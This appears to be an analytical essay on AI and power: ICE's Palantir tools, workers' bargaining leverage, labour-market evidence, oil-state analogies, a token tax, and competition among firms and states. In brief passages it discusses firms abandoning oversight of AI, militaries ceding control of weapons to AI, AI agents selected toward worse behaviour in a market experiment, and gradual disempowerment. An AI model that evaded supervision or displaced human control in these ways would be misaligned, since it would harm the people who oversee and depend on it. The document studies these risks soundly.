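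Members of the public send ICE tips about people they suspect of breaking immigration or criminal law. Since spring 2025, software from the data company Palantir has sorted and summarised these tips, according to NDTV's *How ICE Agents Are Using AI-Powered Tools To Track Protesters, Suspects*. The software, which can also translate tips, uses commercial language models that have had no training on the agency's own data. ICE evidently thinks that a general model with fixed weights is good enough for this work, though the description of the software gives no error rates or hours saved. If the model sorts an important tip wrongly, an officer may never see it.

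Another Palantir tool, ELITE, uses generative AI to extract information from criminal records and warrants. It can map possible targets for deportation, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be correct (Hendrix 2026, *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*). This automates the linking of records that clerks once did by hand. Sworn testimony from officers indicates that ICE also uses ELITE to find "target rich" areas (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan 2026, *From Records to Raids*). If officers raid a whole neighbourhood, a wrong address matters very little to the agency, although it may seriously harm the person living there.

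Homeland Security describes ELITE more modestly, as a tool that produces tidied address data and should not be the main basis for legally significant decisions. This description spares it from the stricter oversight that applies to "high impact" AI. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues say the public still knows too little about the tool's accuracy, the human checks on it or its role in arrests. The government has never published a legally required privacy assessment, and ICE let new employees use the tool before they had passed background checks, according to Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*.

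AI also speeds up the paperwork for warrants and subpoenas, which used to take investigators days to prepare. Jacobs, in *The US just got an AI layer for immigration*, names this as one of the most immediate uses for automation in ICE's newer platform, ImmigrationOS. Slow paperwork was an unintended protection because it forced investigators to choose whom to pursue.

These tools give each ICE officer more names to act on, and some of those names are wrong. In one case Hendrix cites, a face-recognition app misidentified the same woman twice during a raid, although ICE calls the app's results "definitive".

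### What learning on the job would add

A face recogniser barely needs to learn on the job. Police can search for a new suspect by adding one photo to the database, without changing the model's weights. Sudden changes can still make it fail, as face masks did with many systems in 2020 until suppliers released versions trained to recognise masked faces.

Words and habits change faster. If the police start reading messages on one app, the tenants will move to another, and if "banner" gets people arrested, they will write "tablecloth". A language model can sometimes guess the meaning from context. If it can't, an analyst who works out the code can add a sentence to the model's instructions, and every copy will have it the same day. Adding a tool to the 51 on the Xinjiang app's list would have been just as easy. A handful of analysts can keep the instructions up to date for a whole country, whereas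 listening to every call would take 104,000 people.

But someone first has to notice that the targets have changed their habits. Suppose the new habits cut the share of 1,000 targets that the system catches from 99 to 60 per cent. It now flags 600 targets and still wrongly flags about 10,000 other people, so the reviewers have almost as much work as before. They may not realise that anything is wrong, because they never see the 400 targets the system misses. Learning from the reviewers' decisions would not reveal those targets either, because reviewers judge only people the system has flagged. To find them, the police would have to check a sample of unflagged people, recruit informers, or wait for a protest and then check which participants the system had missed.

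Learning on the job would help more with false flags. Reviewers clear about 10,000 people in each round, and a system that learned from these decisions might stop flagging similar people. If it halved the false flags, the review would take 2,000 hours instead of 3,660. The supplier could use the same decisions to train its next version, so learning on the job would mainly save this time some weeks or months sooner. In Xinjiang, where officers had arrest quotas, a system that learned from their decisions would probably have become more confident in its wrong flags, much as the Dutch risk model did.

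Chinese police seem to have little trouble getting new versions of surveillance software. Beraja and colleagues found that a face-recognition company released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half, in the two years after it won its first security contract in a place with recent unrest. They think access to government data is one reason. A police force without such companies nearby would depend more on foreign suppliers, some of which forbid the use of their models for surveillance.

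Using coded language to avoid a fixed model also makes it harder to organise. A code that only the organisers understand is safe, but it cannot bring strangers to a protest, and once it has spread widely enough to do that, the police will probably know it too. Chinese internet users have long written "35 May" for 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen killings, and censors learned the phrase long ago. The tenants' best chance is to organise something new in a few days, before an analyst understands it, and the model's inability to learn gives them a real advantage in doing so.

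The inability of AI models to learn on the job gives almost no protection to people whom the police already know. Kang describes the Yangs, a farming family in eastern China who have spent 16 years protesting against the seizure of their land. More than a dozen cameras surround their house, and the government receives records of their train tickets, hotel bookings and calls. They have tried to reach Beijing about 20 times in recent years, and masked men have often caught them before they could leave. The police need no new skill to see that one of the Yangs has bought a ticket, though they still need people to stop the journey. According to criminal charges sent to the family, stopping their petitions cost about $37,000.

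## Task automation and workers' bargaining power

Workers can lose bargaining power without losing their jobs. Wages depend partly on how well an employer would manage if its workers left, and a model that does even part of their work makes it easier to manage without them. Automation also reduces the employer's losses during a strike, and surveillance makes strikes harder to organise.

### How pay can halve without a dismissal

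In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed what is now a standard way to predict the result of a bargain. Each side has a fallback, which is what it gets if talks fail. An agreement is worth making if the two sides together get more from it than from their fallbacks, and in the simplest version they split that gain evenly.

Suppose a firm earns 100 with its workers and nothing without them, and the workers could earn 20 elsewhere. An agreement adds 100 − 0 − 20 = 80 to what the two sides would earn separately. If they split this gain equally, the workers earn 20 + 40 = 60 and the firm keeps 40. The firm then buys a fixed-weight model that would let it earn 60 without workers. An agreement now adds only 100 − 60 − 20 = 20, so the workers earn 20 + 10 = 30, half their previous pay for the same work, and the firm keeps 70.

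If R is what the firm earns with its workers, F what it could earn without them and W what they could earn elsewhere, the wage is (R + W − F) ÷ 2. Each unit the model adds to F lowers the wage by half a unit. Both sides gain from an agreement as long as F + W is less than R. With R at 100 and W at 20, that means F must be below 80. As F rises from 0 to 80, the wage falls from 60 to 20 and nobody is dismissed. Above 80, the firm does better without the workers.

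A model that cannot learn on the job may never automate 80 percent of a job's tasks, if Patel is right about how much of most jobs people learn by doing them. But it lowers pay long before that point. Doubts about whether AI can learn on the job are therefore a better reason to expect people to keep their jobs than to keep their current wages.

The doubts do help workers in a long strike, because nobody is there to catch the model's errors as conditions change. A firm that could earn 60 without its staff in the first month might average only 40 over half a year. If both sides expected a strike that long, the wage would be (100 + 20 − 40) ÷ 2 = 40.

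The calculation assumes that the workers bargain as one group and would all leave together. A worker who negotiates alone has a much weaker threat, because her colleagues would carry on without her, so well-organised workers lose the most when the firm adopts the model. The calculation also assumes that W stays at 20. If other employers buy the same model, the workers' alternatives get worse too, and with W at 10 the wage falls to 25. The even split is also an assumption, and a firm that can wait longer than its workers may get more than half of the gain. However, a minimum wage or a long contract can hold pay up for years after the firm's fallback has improved.

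*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical paper, models an economy in which workers displaced by automation compete for the remaining jobs. This competition lowers wages, which reduces the savings from further automation and so slows it. In the extreme case, the remaining workers keep their jobs because their wages are little more than the cost of using machines instead.

### When AI makes workers harder to replace

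AI can also strengthen workers' bargaining power. Suppose the firm earns nothing from the model without workers, but the model raises what the firm earns with them from 100 to 160. The wage rises from 60 to (160 + 20 − 0) ÷ 2 = 90. If the model also lets the firm earn 60 without workers, the wage stays at 60. The wage rises if the model adds more to the firm's earnings with workers than without them, and falls if it adds less.

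The same software can strengthen or weaken a worker's bargaining power. A caseworker in a housing office who uses a model to search the rulebook can process more claims, which makes her more valuable to the office. But if she goes on strike, the office can use the same model to draft decisions in her place.

In the case where the wage returns to 60, the workers' share of the firm's earnings still drops from 60 per cent to 37.5 per cent. Some economists expect a similar pattern across whole economies, with pay rising as labour's share falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that labour's share of output in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is above the level that would maximise wages, so more automation should raise pay while lowering the share. They attribute 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to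 a falling labour share. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which AI lowers wages only if it can replace labour more easily than existing estimates suggest.

These theories give good reasons to doubt that AI must make workers poorer. But they describe competitive economies, in which pay follows what an extra worker adds to output, so they leave out the threat to walk away. The argument about leverage concerns how easily an employer can do without a worker, and she can become easier to do without even as her pay rises. Autor and Kausik themselves expect the falling share to cause serious social and political problems.

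### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most discussed evidence on AI and jobs comes from three Stanford economists who have tracked American payrolls since 2025. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people each month. The economists rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up, divide them into five groups, and compare each group's employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, with its employment in June 2026.

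The study finds no sign of mass job losses. Employment grew by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among people aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Since 89 ÷ 110 is 0.81, young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. By the same calculation, the gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. There is no comparable gap among older workers.

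The firms reduced young people's employment by hiring fewer of them. Fewer workers left than before, in exposed and unexposed jobs alike. The losses are also concentrated in jobs where people hand tasks over to AI. Using a classification of conversations with Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell about 10 per cent further for each standard deviation increase in this kind of use. Where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. These two kinds of use roughly correspond to a model that raises F and one that raises R.

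The age pattern also fits the sceptics' view of fixed-weight AI. Young workers' employment has grown most slowly in occupations that rely on knowledge written down in textbooks and procedures, which a trained model already contains. Older workers have done better in occupations that depend on practice. But firms get experienced workers by hiring inexperienced ones. If firms keep hiring fewer inexperienced workers, people with practical knowledge will become scarcer and gain bargaining power for some years, while fewer people will have the chance to acquire that knowledge.

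Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused any of this. When they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths drops from 18 to 9 per cent. Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic and were already shrinking before ChatGPT, although they have since fallen well below their earlier level. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 percentage points in the payroll sample but only about 2 in a large national government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero.

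### Remote work as a rival explanation

Rising interest rates could also have cut hiring, and economists including Iscenko and Millet (2026) dispute that the Stanford figures show an effect of AI. But the Stanford estimate hardly changes after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the occupations most exposed to AI are mostly ones that people can do from home.

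Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested AI and remote work against each other as explanations for the fall in junior hiring, using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Considered separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's AI exposure or its suitability for remote work predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When the calculation includes both, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks and is often indistinguishable from zero. Lambert and Schindler suggest that managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners who work from home, which makes beginners less worthwhile to hire.

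The timing of the downturn in young people's employment supports those who doubt that AI caused it. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, in the newsletter Forked Lightning, notes that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, likewise finds that the rise in youth unemployment came before AI spread quickly.

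Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply with their own payroll data. They copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share. They also found slower growth for young people in exposed jobs that cannot be done from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Remote work alone does not explain that slowdown. Neither result refutes the other, because the two teams use different records and define "junior" differently, one by age and the other by role and work history. Forked Lightning's title suggests a way to combine the results. Remote work may have split junior jobs into separate written tasks, which made them easier to automate.

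If AI had shut many graduates out of work, the effect would likely have been visible in the summer of 2026. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used American household survey data for June, July and August. They found that unemployment among recent graduates was not significantly higher than in earlier summers and had not risen relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Fairlie and Wu did find some link between unemployment and occupations that offer remote work.

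Their result is compatible with the Stanford one. A graduate who hoped to become an analyst and now works in a café counts as employed. In the payroll sample, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent. In the bargaining calculation, the graduate's W would be lower, because her alternative to any office job offer is now the café.

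According to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the financial software company Ramp and the research firm Revelio Labs studied more than 21,000 American firms and found that the heaviest spenders on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12 per cent in the two years after adopting it. Firms that are growing anyway can afford more software and more people, so this does not show that AI created the jobs, but it is evidence against the idea that firms which buy a lot of AI quickly stop needing beginners.

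At most, therefore, part of a shortfall among workers under 26 in certain occupations can reasonably be attributed to AI so far, and nobody can yet say how large a part. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank reached much the same view of the European data.

### Pay and strikes

The bargaining calculation predicts lower pay in jobs that survive, but the Stanford data show fewer jobs for the young and little change in base pay. Among people who stayed with the same firm, real pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was not specific to young workers. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear relation to exposure. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. Employers also dislike cutting the pay of existing staff, so when their fallback improves they may leave posts empty instead. This is a plausible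 explanation for the mismatch, but the evidence does not yet confirm it.

Other studies of pay have conflicting results. Lambert and Schindler summarise work by Azar and colleagues in which average wages fell by 4.5 per cent in firms exposed to AI, and starting wages for junior posts fell by 6.3 per cent. Because that study relies on measures of exposure, it may be picking up the effects of remote work. Humlum and Vestergaard avoided this problem by linking surveys of AI use in Denmark to official earnings records, and found little effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports a finding by Joshua Mask, an economist there, that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earn less than others, with no consistent penalty in occupations exposed to AI.

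None of these studies measures F, the amount a firm could earn if its staff walked out. A strike is the most direct test. TikTok's content moderators in Germany went on strike in July 2025 because they feared that AI was taking their jobs, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*. They were probably in a weaker position than Hollywood's writers, because a video platform can let its software keep removing posts for a while and accept more mistakes. A single strike can't show a trend, and a count of strikes would be ambiguous, because few strikes could mean that workers are content or that they know they would lose.

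### Who pays for the state

Lower wages have political effects partly through taxes. Suppose the government takes 30 per cent of both wages and profits in the firm described above. Before the firm bought the model, the government collected 18 from wages and 12 from profit. Afterwards it collects 9 and 21. The total is still 30, but the share that comes from the firm's owner rises from 40 to 70 per cent. If the owner threatens to move the business abroad, the government now has more reason to listen to him. If the government taxes profits at only 15 per cent and wages still at 30, its revenue also falls after the firm buys the model, from 24 to 19.5.

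Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) worry about both effects in *Position*, a paper arguing for a new tax on AI. They use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxing labour, as a share of national income: (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut back their taxable work when taxes rise. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent when labour's share is 60 per cent, roughly its current level in the United States, and would be 26 per cent if labour's share fell to 30 per cent.

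If models weakened the bargaining position of only some office staff, the government would still get most of its income from the same sources as now, including a great deal from workers. Partial automation is enough to affect wages, but a government would stop needing its citizens' taxes only if most of the economy were automated. Doubts about whether AI can learn on the job apply most strongly to automation on that scale.

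### What oil states show

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that relied on AI revenue to one that relies on oil revenue. Irwin and colleagues extend the comparison, arguing that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman neglect their people because they earn their money from oil, and leave most of them in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have long given citizens public jobs, cheap fuel and low taxes. A stronger version of the argument is that such governments can buy their citizens' acceptance without having to offer them a vote.

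Political scientists have argued for over two decades about whether oil has this effect. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income and region. He suggested that oil money lets governments tax lightly, spend generously and pay for repression.

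Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons may reverse cause and effect, since a badly governed country may rely on oil because it has developed little else. They followed individual countries over much longer periods, some from before they produced any oil, and asked whether each became less democratic as its reliance grew. They found no such effect over the long run. If anything, countries became slightly more democratic.

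Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross answered in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that this long view mixes two eras. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took most of the profits from oil in many producing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry, and oil began to hold back democracy only once they controlled the money. Kevin Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) uses oil discoveries, which depend less on politics than exports do. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, about what Iraq started with, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its earlier trend after three decades.

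The evidence suggests that oil rents have a real but conditional effect, which is mostly to help existing autocracies last. It gives much less reason to think that oil rents would end a settled democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. In praising its tax system, Irwin and colleagues themselves list Norway among the states that live on oil rents.

If Andersen and Ross are right, how closely AI resembles oil depends on who collects the profits. A country whose firms rent models from foreign suppliers resembles an oil producer of the 1950s, because most of the money goes abroad and the government still depends on its taxpayers. The United States and China, where most leading suppliers are based, could more closely resemble the oil states of the period after 1970. Even there, AI revenue would depend on customers who can pay, whereas a government can sell oil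 to foreigners even if its own people have no money.

### A tax on tokens

Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI before governments lose the incentive to look after people. Their token tax is a surcharge on the tokens that a model processes for a customer. At a rate of 10 per cent, the government gets ten cents for each dollar of tokens billed. The tax applies in the customer's country, so that countries without AI companies also collect something. It covers only suppliers above a certain revenue and only use by final consumers. A chatbot that one business sells to another is exempt, because taxing it would discourage investment.

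Suppliers would have a reason to under-report token use, so the company that runs the data centre would check their figures. It would first try to count tokens from outside, without seeing the model's workings. If that failed, it would charge a standard rate based on average use for that type of model. As a last resort, inspectors would get access to the model itself. Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody can yet do the first two reliably, so their claim that token taxes are highly auditable is a prediction about future methods.

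They also consider the objection that AI companies might move to countries with lower taxes, and propose exemptions for small firms and a gradual start. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies, so they suggest that groups of countries act together. They argue against taxing computation directly, although it is easier to measure, because a supplier that halved the computation needed for the same text would pay half the tax even though the text replaced just as much human work. Their proposal is weakest when a firm downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines, because there is no supplier to bill and no data-centre company to check. For this case, they suggest registering advanced chips.

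The exemption for businesses is a more basic weakness if the aim is to protect people's leverage. The firm in the bargaining example would pay no tax for using its model to replace workers, so its fallback would stay at 60 and their wage at 30. If the government also taxed business use, and replacing the staff cost the firm 10 in tax, its fallback would drop to 50 and the wage would rise to 35, even if the firm never ran the model or paid the tax. But if the staff used the model as heavily as the firm would to replace them, the tax would lower both R and F by 10, and the wage would stay at 30.

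The tax might work better as a way to fund public support for people who lose work. But it would also make the state depend more on AI revenue, which is the concern behind the comparison with oil. Taxing final consumers would reduce this problem a little, because the government would still need them to have money to spend.

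## Competition between firms and states as the process that adapts

In the bargaining example, the firm that bought a model kept 70 of the 100 it earned, up from 40. It can use the extra money to cut prices, open new branches or buy a rival that still pays the old wages. If many firms do the same, the economy reorganises around AI even though no model's weights have changed.

Patel's critics can also reply that AI systems do not have to learn on the job, because competition makes the organisations that use them adapt. On this view, organisations that delegate more work to AI grow, and the rest copy them, sell to them or close. Each organisation also switches to a better model when a supplier releases one.

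### Selection without foresight

The economist Armen Alchian described this process in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He objected to the assumption that firms maximise their profits, since nobody can foresee which choice will turn out best. He assumed only that firms survive if they make money and disappear if they make losses, whatever their owners intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, the only traffic still moving is on that road. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic still moving will be on that road instead, though no driver has changed route.

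Alchian's example about wages applies almost directly to AI. Suppose wages rise, and every employer tells a researcher that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used fewer workers and more machines now have lower costs, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers. Similarly, every manager could truthfully deny replacing staff with AI while the firms that employed more people went out of business.

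Also, a firm only has to do better than its competitors. A model that makes the seasonal-income mistake every winter can still spread if those mistakes cost the firm less than a rival spends on payroll.

A firm or state that survives competition may simply have been lucky. Alchian borrowed an example in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its scores are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. If a few firms that delegated work to AI early are thriving in 2026, we would need to know how many others did the same and failed before crediting AI with their success.

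### How fast the delegating firms spread

The replicator rule, which biologists also use, gives the speed of this process. If a group of firms holds a share x of the market and grows at rate g a year while the market grows at rate ḡ, its share next year is x(1 + g) ÷ (1 + ḡ). The group gains share only while it grows faster than the market.

Suppose firms that delegate heavily to AI hold 10 per cent of a market and their sales grow by 10 per cent a year, while other firms' sales grow by 5 per cent. The market grows by 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 per cent in the first year, and the delegating firms' share rises to 0.1 × 1.10 ÷ 1.055, or 10.4 per cent. Their sales start at one-ninth of the other firms' sales, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.10 ÷ 1.05 each year. They reach half the market when the ratio reaches 1, after ln 9 ÷ ln(1.10 ÷ 1.05), or about 47 years. If their sales grow by 25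 per cent a year instead, they reach half in about 13 years.

Few firms outgrow their rivals by even five percentage points a year for 47 years, so growth alone is too slow to support the argument. Imitation is much faster. If a tenth of the remaining market switches to delegation each year, the delegating firms reach half the market in under six years, even if they grow no faster than the others. Takeovers are faster still, because a firm with 10 per cent of the market immediately doubles its share if it buys a rival of equal size and runs it the same way.

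The faster routes depend on people, however. A manager has to notice what a competitor is doing, guess why it works and adapt it to her own firm. Most of the learning in this supposedly automatic process is therefore done by managers, consultants and buyers. They are far fewer than the staff they might replace with AI, so their role does not protect those staff.

The growth gap also depends partly on law. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for AI. If removing that difference cut the delegating firms' growth from 10 to 8 per cent, they would take 78 years instead of 47 to reach half the market. Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon have, which would widen the gap before AI could do the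 work.

### Whether organisations really evolve

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection to AI: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all three, since companies want different systems for different jobs, developers reuse old designs and data, and buyers copy some systems more than others. In his fictional example, a company's AI runs for months or years without needing correction, so the company stops supervising it to save money, and companies that refuse to do the same lose out.

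Organisations meet the conditions for selection unevenly. They vary widely in how much they delegate to AI, but less in the models they use, because many rent the same few. Inheritance between firms is weaker. Alchian treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, but the economist Sidney Winter objected that firms cannot copy a success if nobody knows what caused it. For example, a company may copy its rival's chatbot without knowing that the rival relies on three experienced employees to correct the chatbot's mistakes. However, AI makes inheritance within a company more exact, because the company can install the same instructions and notes, word for word, in every branch and every business it buys.

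In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but argue that evolution can resemble natural selection to a greater or lesser degree. The resemblance is weaker when designers plan large changes and when separate lineages borrow from one another, both of which happen constantly in AI. They prefer to compare AI with domesticated animals, which breeders have selected for docility, and doubt that even ruthless market competition would make AI selfish. However, they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and predicts that AI selected by people for its usefulness will be submissive, even sycophantic.

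This argument is a good reply to the fear that competition will breed rebellious machines, but it offers little reassurance about power concentration or gradual disempowerment, which don't require rebellion. Breeders made cattle docile for the farmer's benefit. A mayor choosing between AI systems will also prefer the docile one, and so will an employer who wants to depend less on his staff. Developers borrow from one another's AI lineages, which makes AI development less Darwinian but also makes delegation to AI spread faster.

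### One unchanged model in two markets

Until recently there was little experimental evidence that a population of AI systems could adapt while each system stayed the same. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) provides some. The experiment used 20 AI agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a system prompt that the model had rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable agents. The agents had no memory and received no feedback or explanation of how the payments worked.

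In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. Agents were right 37 per cent of the time at first, so the average agent lost 215 units a round (0.63 × 500 − 100). An agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. By the last round, average accuracy was 94 per cent, and the surviving instructions were to work step by step and check calculations.

In the other market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token an agent wrote cost one unit. Average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. One surviving instruction read "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

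Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they replaced agents at random, and accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise was not statistically significant, but the rewriting itself may have pushed agents towards more careful work. Final accuracy was still significantly higher in the first market than with random replacement, and significantly lower in the second.

The experiment shows that selection among users' instructions can change how a fixed-weight model behaves. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that the case is small and artificial, with one model, one type of task and some settings adjusted in a pilot. The experiment also does not answer Patel's main point, because Claude could already do this arithmetic when it wrote out its working, and selection favored instructions that made it do so. Selecting among those instructions could not have given Claude information it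 lacked, such as which landlord in the housing office's district invents tenants.

Competition between firms reveals little about such details because each success or failure carries so little information. Finding out which of 1,000 firms did best gives about as much information as ten yes-or-no answers, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while a new caseworker may get ten corrections in her first week. Competition can therefore show that delegating claims is profitable, but the model won't handle them well until somebody writes the notes or the supplier retrains it.

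### What customers reward

The token market shows that competition can have side effects. Its rules charged for length and did not reward wrong answers, but accuracy still fell because the model calculates better when it writes more. Biologists call characteristics linked in this way correlated traits.

Workers' leverage could disappear in the same way. Customers pay for cheap and fast service, and a firm may provide it by depending less on its staff. The staff could lose influence without any customer asking for it, and few customers pay to prevent it. Competition works in buyers' favour when they can check what they care about, as in the first market, but even then people do not always buy what is good for them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a "survival of the most addictive" among products that compete for attention.

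Customers could in principle reward firms that keep people in charge. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which models competing AI lineages mathematically, implies that this would work only if customers identified those firms accurately enough. In the model, a benefit that every lineage shares gives no advantage to those that behave well. People have to reward the well-behaved lineages in particular, and if they identify them too poorly, selection favours no good behaviour.

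Competition can favour firms that only pretend to have human review. Suppose review costs a firm 6 per cent of its revenue, and customers pay 10 per cent more to firms they believe do it. If customers judge correctly with probability q, an honest firm gains 10q − 6 per cent on average and a firm that pretends gains 10(1 − q) per cent. Honesty pays better only if q is above 0.8, so customers would have to judge correctly more than four times out of five, which is hard to do from outside the firm.

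Legislators can avoid this problem by setting one rule for all firms. California's ban on firing decisions made by AI alone applies to every employer in the state, so none can lawfully gain an edge over local rivals by leaving those decisions to AI. Public anger that leads to such a law is the kind of counter-pressure that, according to *Why do we need social singularity?*, gradual scenarios leave out. Competitors based elsewhere can still undercut Californian firms, and firms can still profit from pretending to comply if nobody inspects them.

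### Monopoly and slack

Selection also weakens where rivals are few. A monopoly can waste money for decades without failing, and a firm that has rivals but comfortable profits may keep staff it could replace, out of loyalty or habit. The housing office cannot go bankrupt. If competition were the only reason to delegate work to AI, public offices would be among the last places to do it.

This protects workers from competition but not from an employer like the mayor, who has other reasons to want the model. Selection among organisations therefore matters much less for power concentration than one person's decision does. It matters much more for gradual disempowerment, where it is why people keep contributing to a result that each of them dislikes.

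According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), people will at first decide which AI systems get computing resources, and so which designs spread. They could use this control to hold back a harmful design that would otherwise win. But if only a few people control the resources, limiting gradual disempowerment in this way adds to the risk of power concentration.

### Arms races between states

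States almost never cease to exist. Tanisha Fazal, a political scientist, shows in *State Death* (2007) that the violent takeover of whole states became very rare after 1945. Selection by elimination can therefore explain little about how states adopt AI. States copy each other because they fear the consequences of not doing so, and this fear can spread AI adoption much faster than conquest would.

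Hendrycks gives the example of commanders who estimate that handing more control to AI carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their weapons, but that they will certainly lose the war if only the enemy does so. Commanders who regard defeat as the end of their country may accept that risk, and the enemy's commanders reason the same way. Once both have delegated, neither has gained an advantage, and if the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. Both would be safer if neither had delegated, but neither can safely hold back unless the other does too.

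The example assumes that delegating to AI wins the war, which is less certain if the weapons run on fixed-weight models and the enemy keeps changing tactics. A general who knew this would have a military reason to keep people involved, but he would have to be fairly sure, because he would lose the war if he were wrong.

### Delegating because rivals do

The best evidence that fear of rivals drives companies is what executives say about themselves. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, published in May 2025, 64 per cent said that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value of those technologies. IBM sells AI, and the question was about technologies in general. Still, the result makes it more likely that fear of falling behind was one reason large companies in McKinsey's survey were adding AI agents so fast. Alchian expected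 firms to copy others that seemed successful when they could not work out the best choice themselves, partly because managers who imitate avoid making decisions that others might later find inexcusable.

Firms also reverse decisions to automate. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. A rival that had copied Klarna in 2024 would have made the same mistake. If customers notice the lower quality, competition can lead firms to hire people again, although perhaps fewer of them and on worse terms.

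Armed forces cite their rivals as a reason more openly. In July 2025 Hegseth allowed colonels and navy captains to buy and test small drones on their own authority, and justified the change by pointing to the millions of cheap drones that America's adversaries make each year. People pilot most such drones, so this is evidence of a race in numbers more than of handing decisions to machines. The war in Ukraine comes closer to showing such a handover. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can finish its attack without the link has an advantage. Engineers on each side therefore have a reason to automate the last few seconds of an attack, whether or not anyone wants autonomous weapons as policy.

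### Attempts at restraint

Hendrycks proposes that companies and states cooperate until the competitive pressure disappears. He points to treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to aviation, where common safety rules accompanied a 95 per cent fall in deaths on American commercial flights over 20 years. These are fair precedents, but aircraft makers could not easily gain by secretly skipping the rules, because crashes are public, and inspectors can count missiles. It is much harder to check whether an officer who approves targets chosen by AI has really looked at them.

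A company that restrains itself unilaterally can reverse that decision when competition changes. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025, and two of its executives cited a global competition for AI leadership when they explained its new principles. Defence contracts may have been as strong a motive as this competition, but because the promises bound only Google, it got nothing from its rivals in return.

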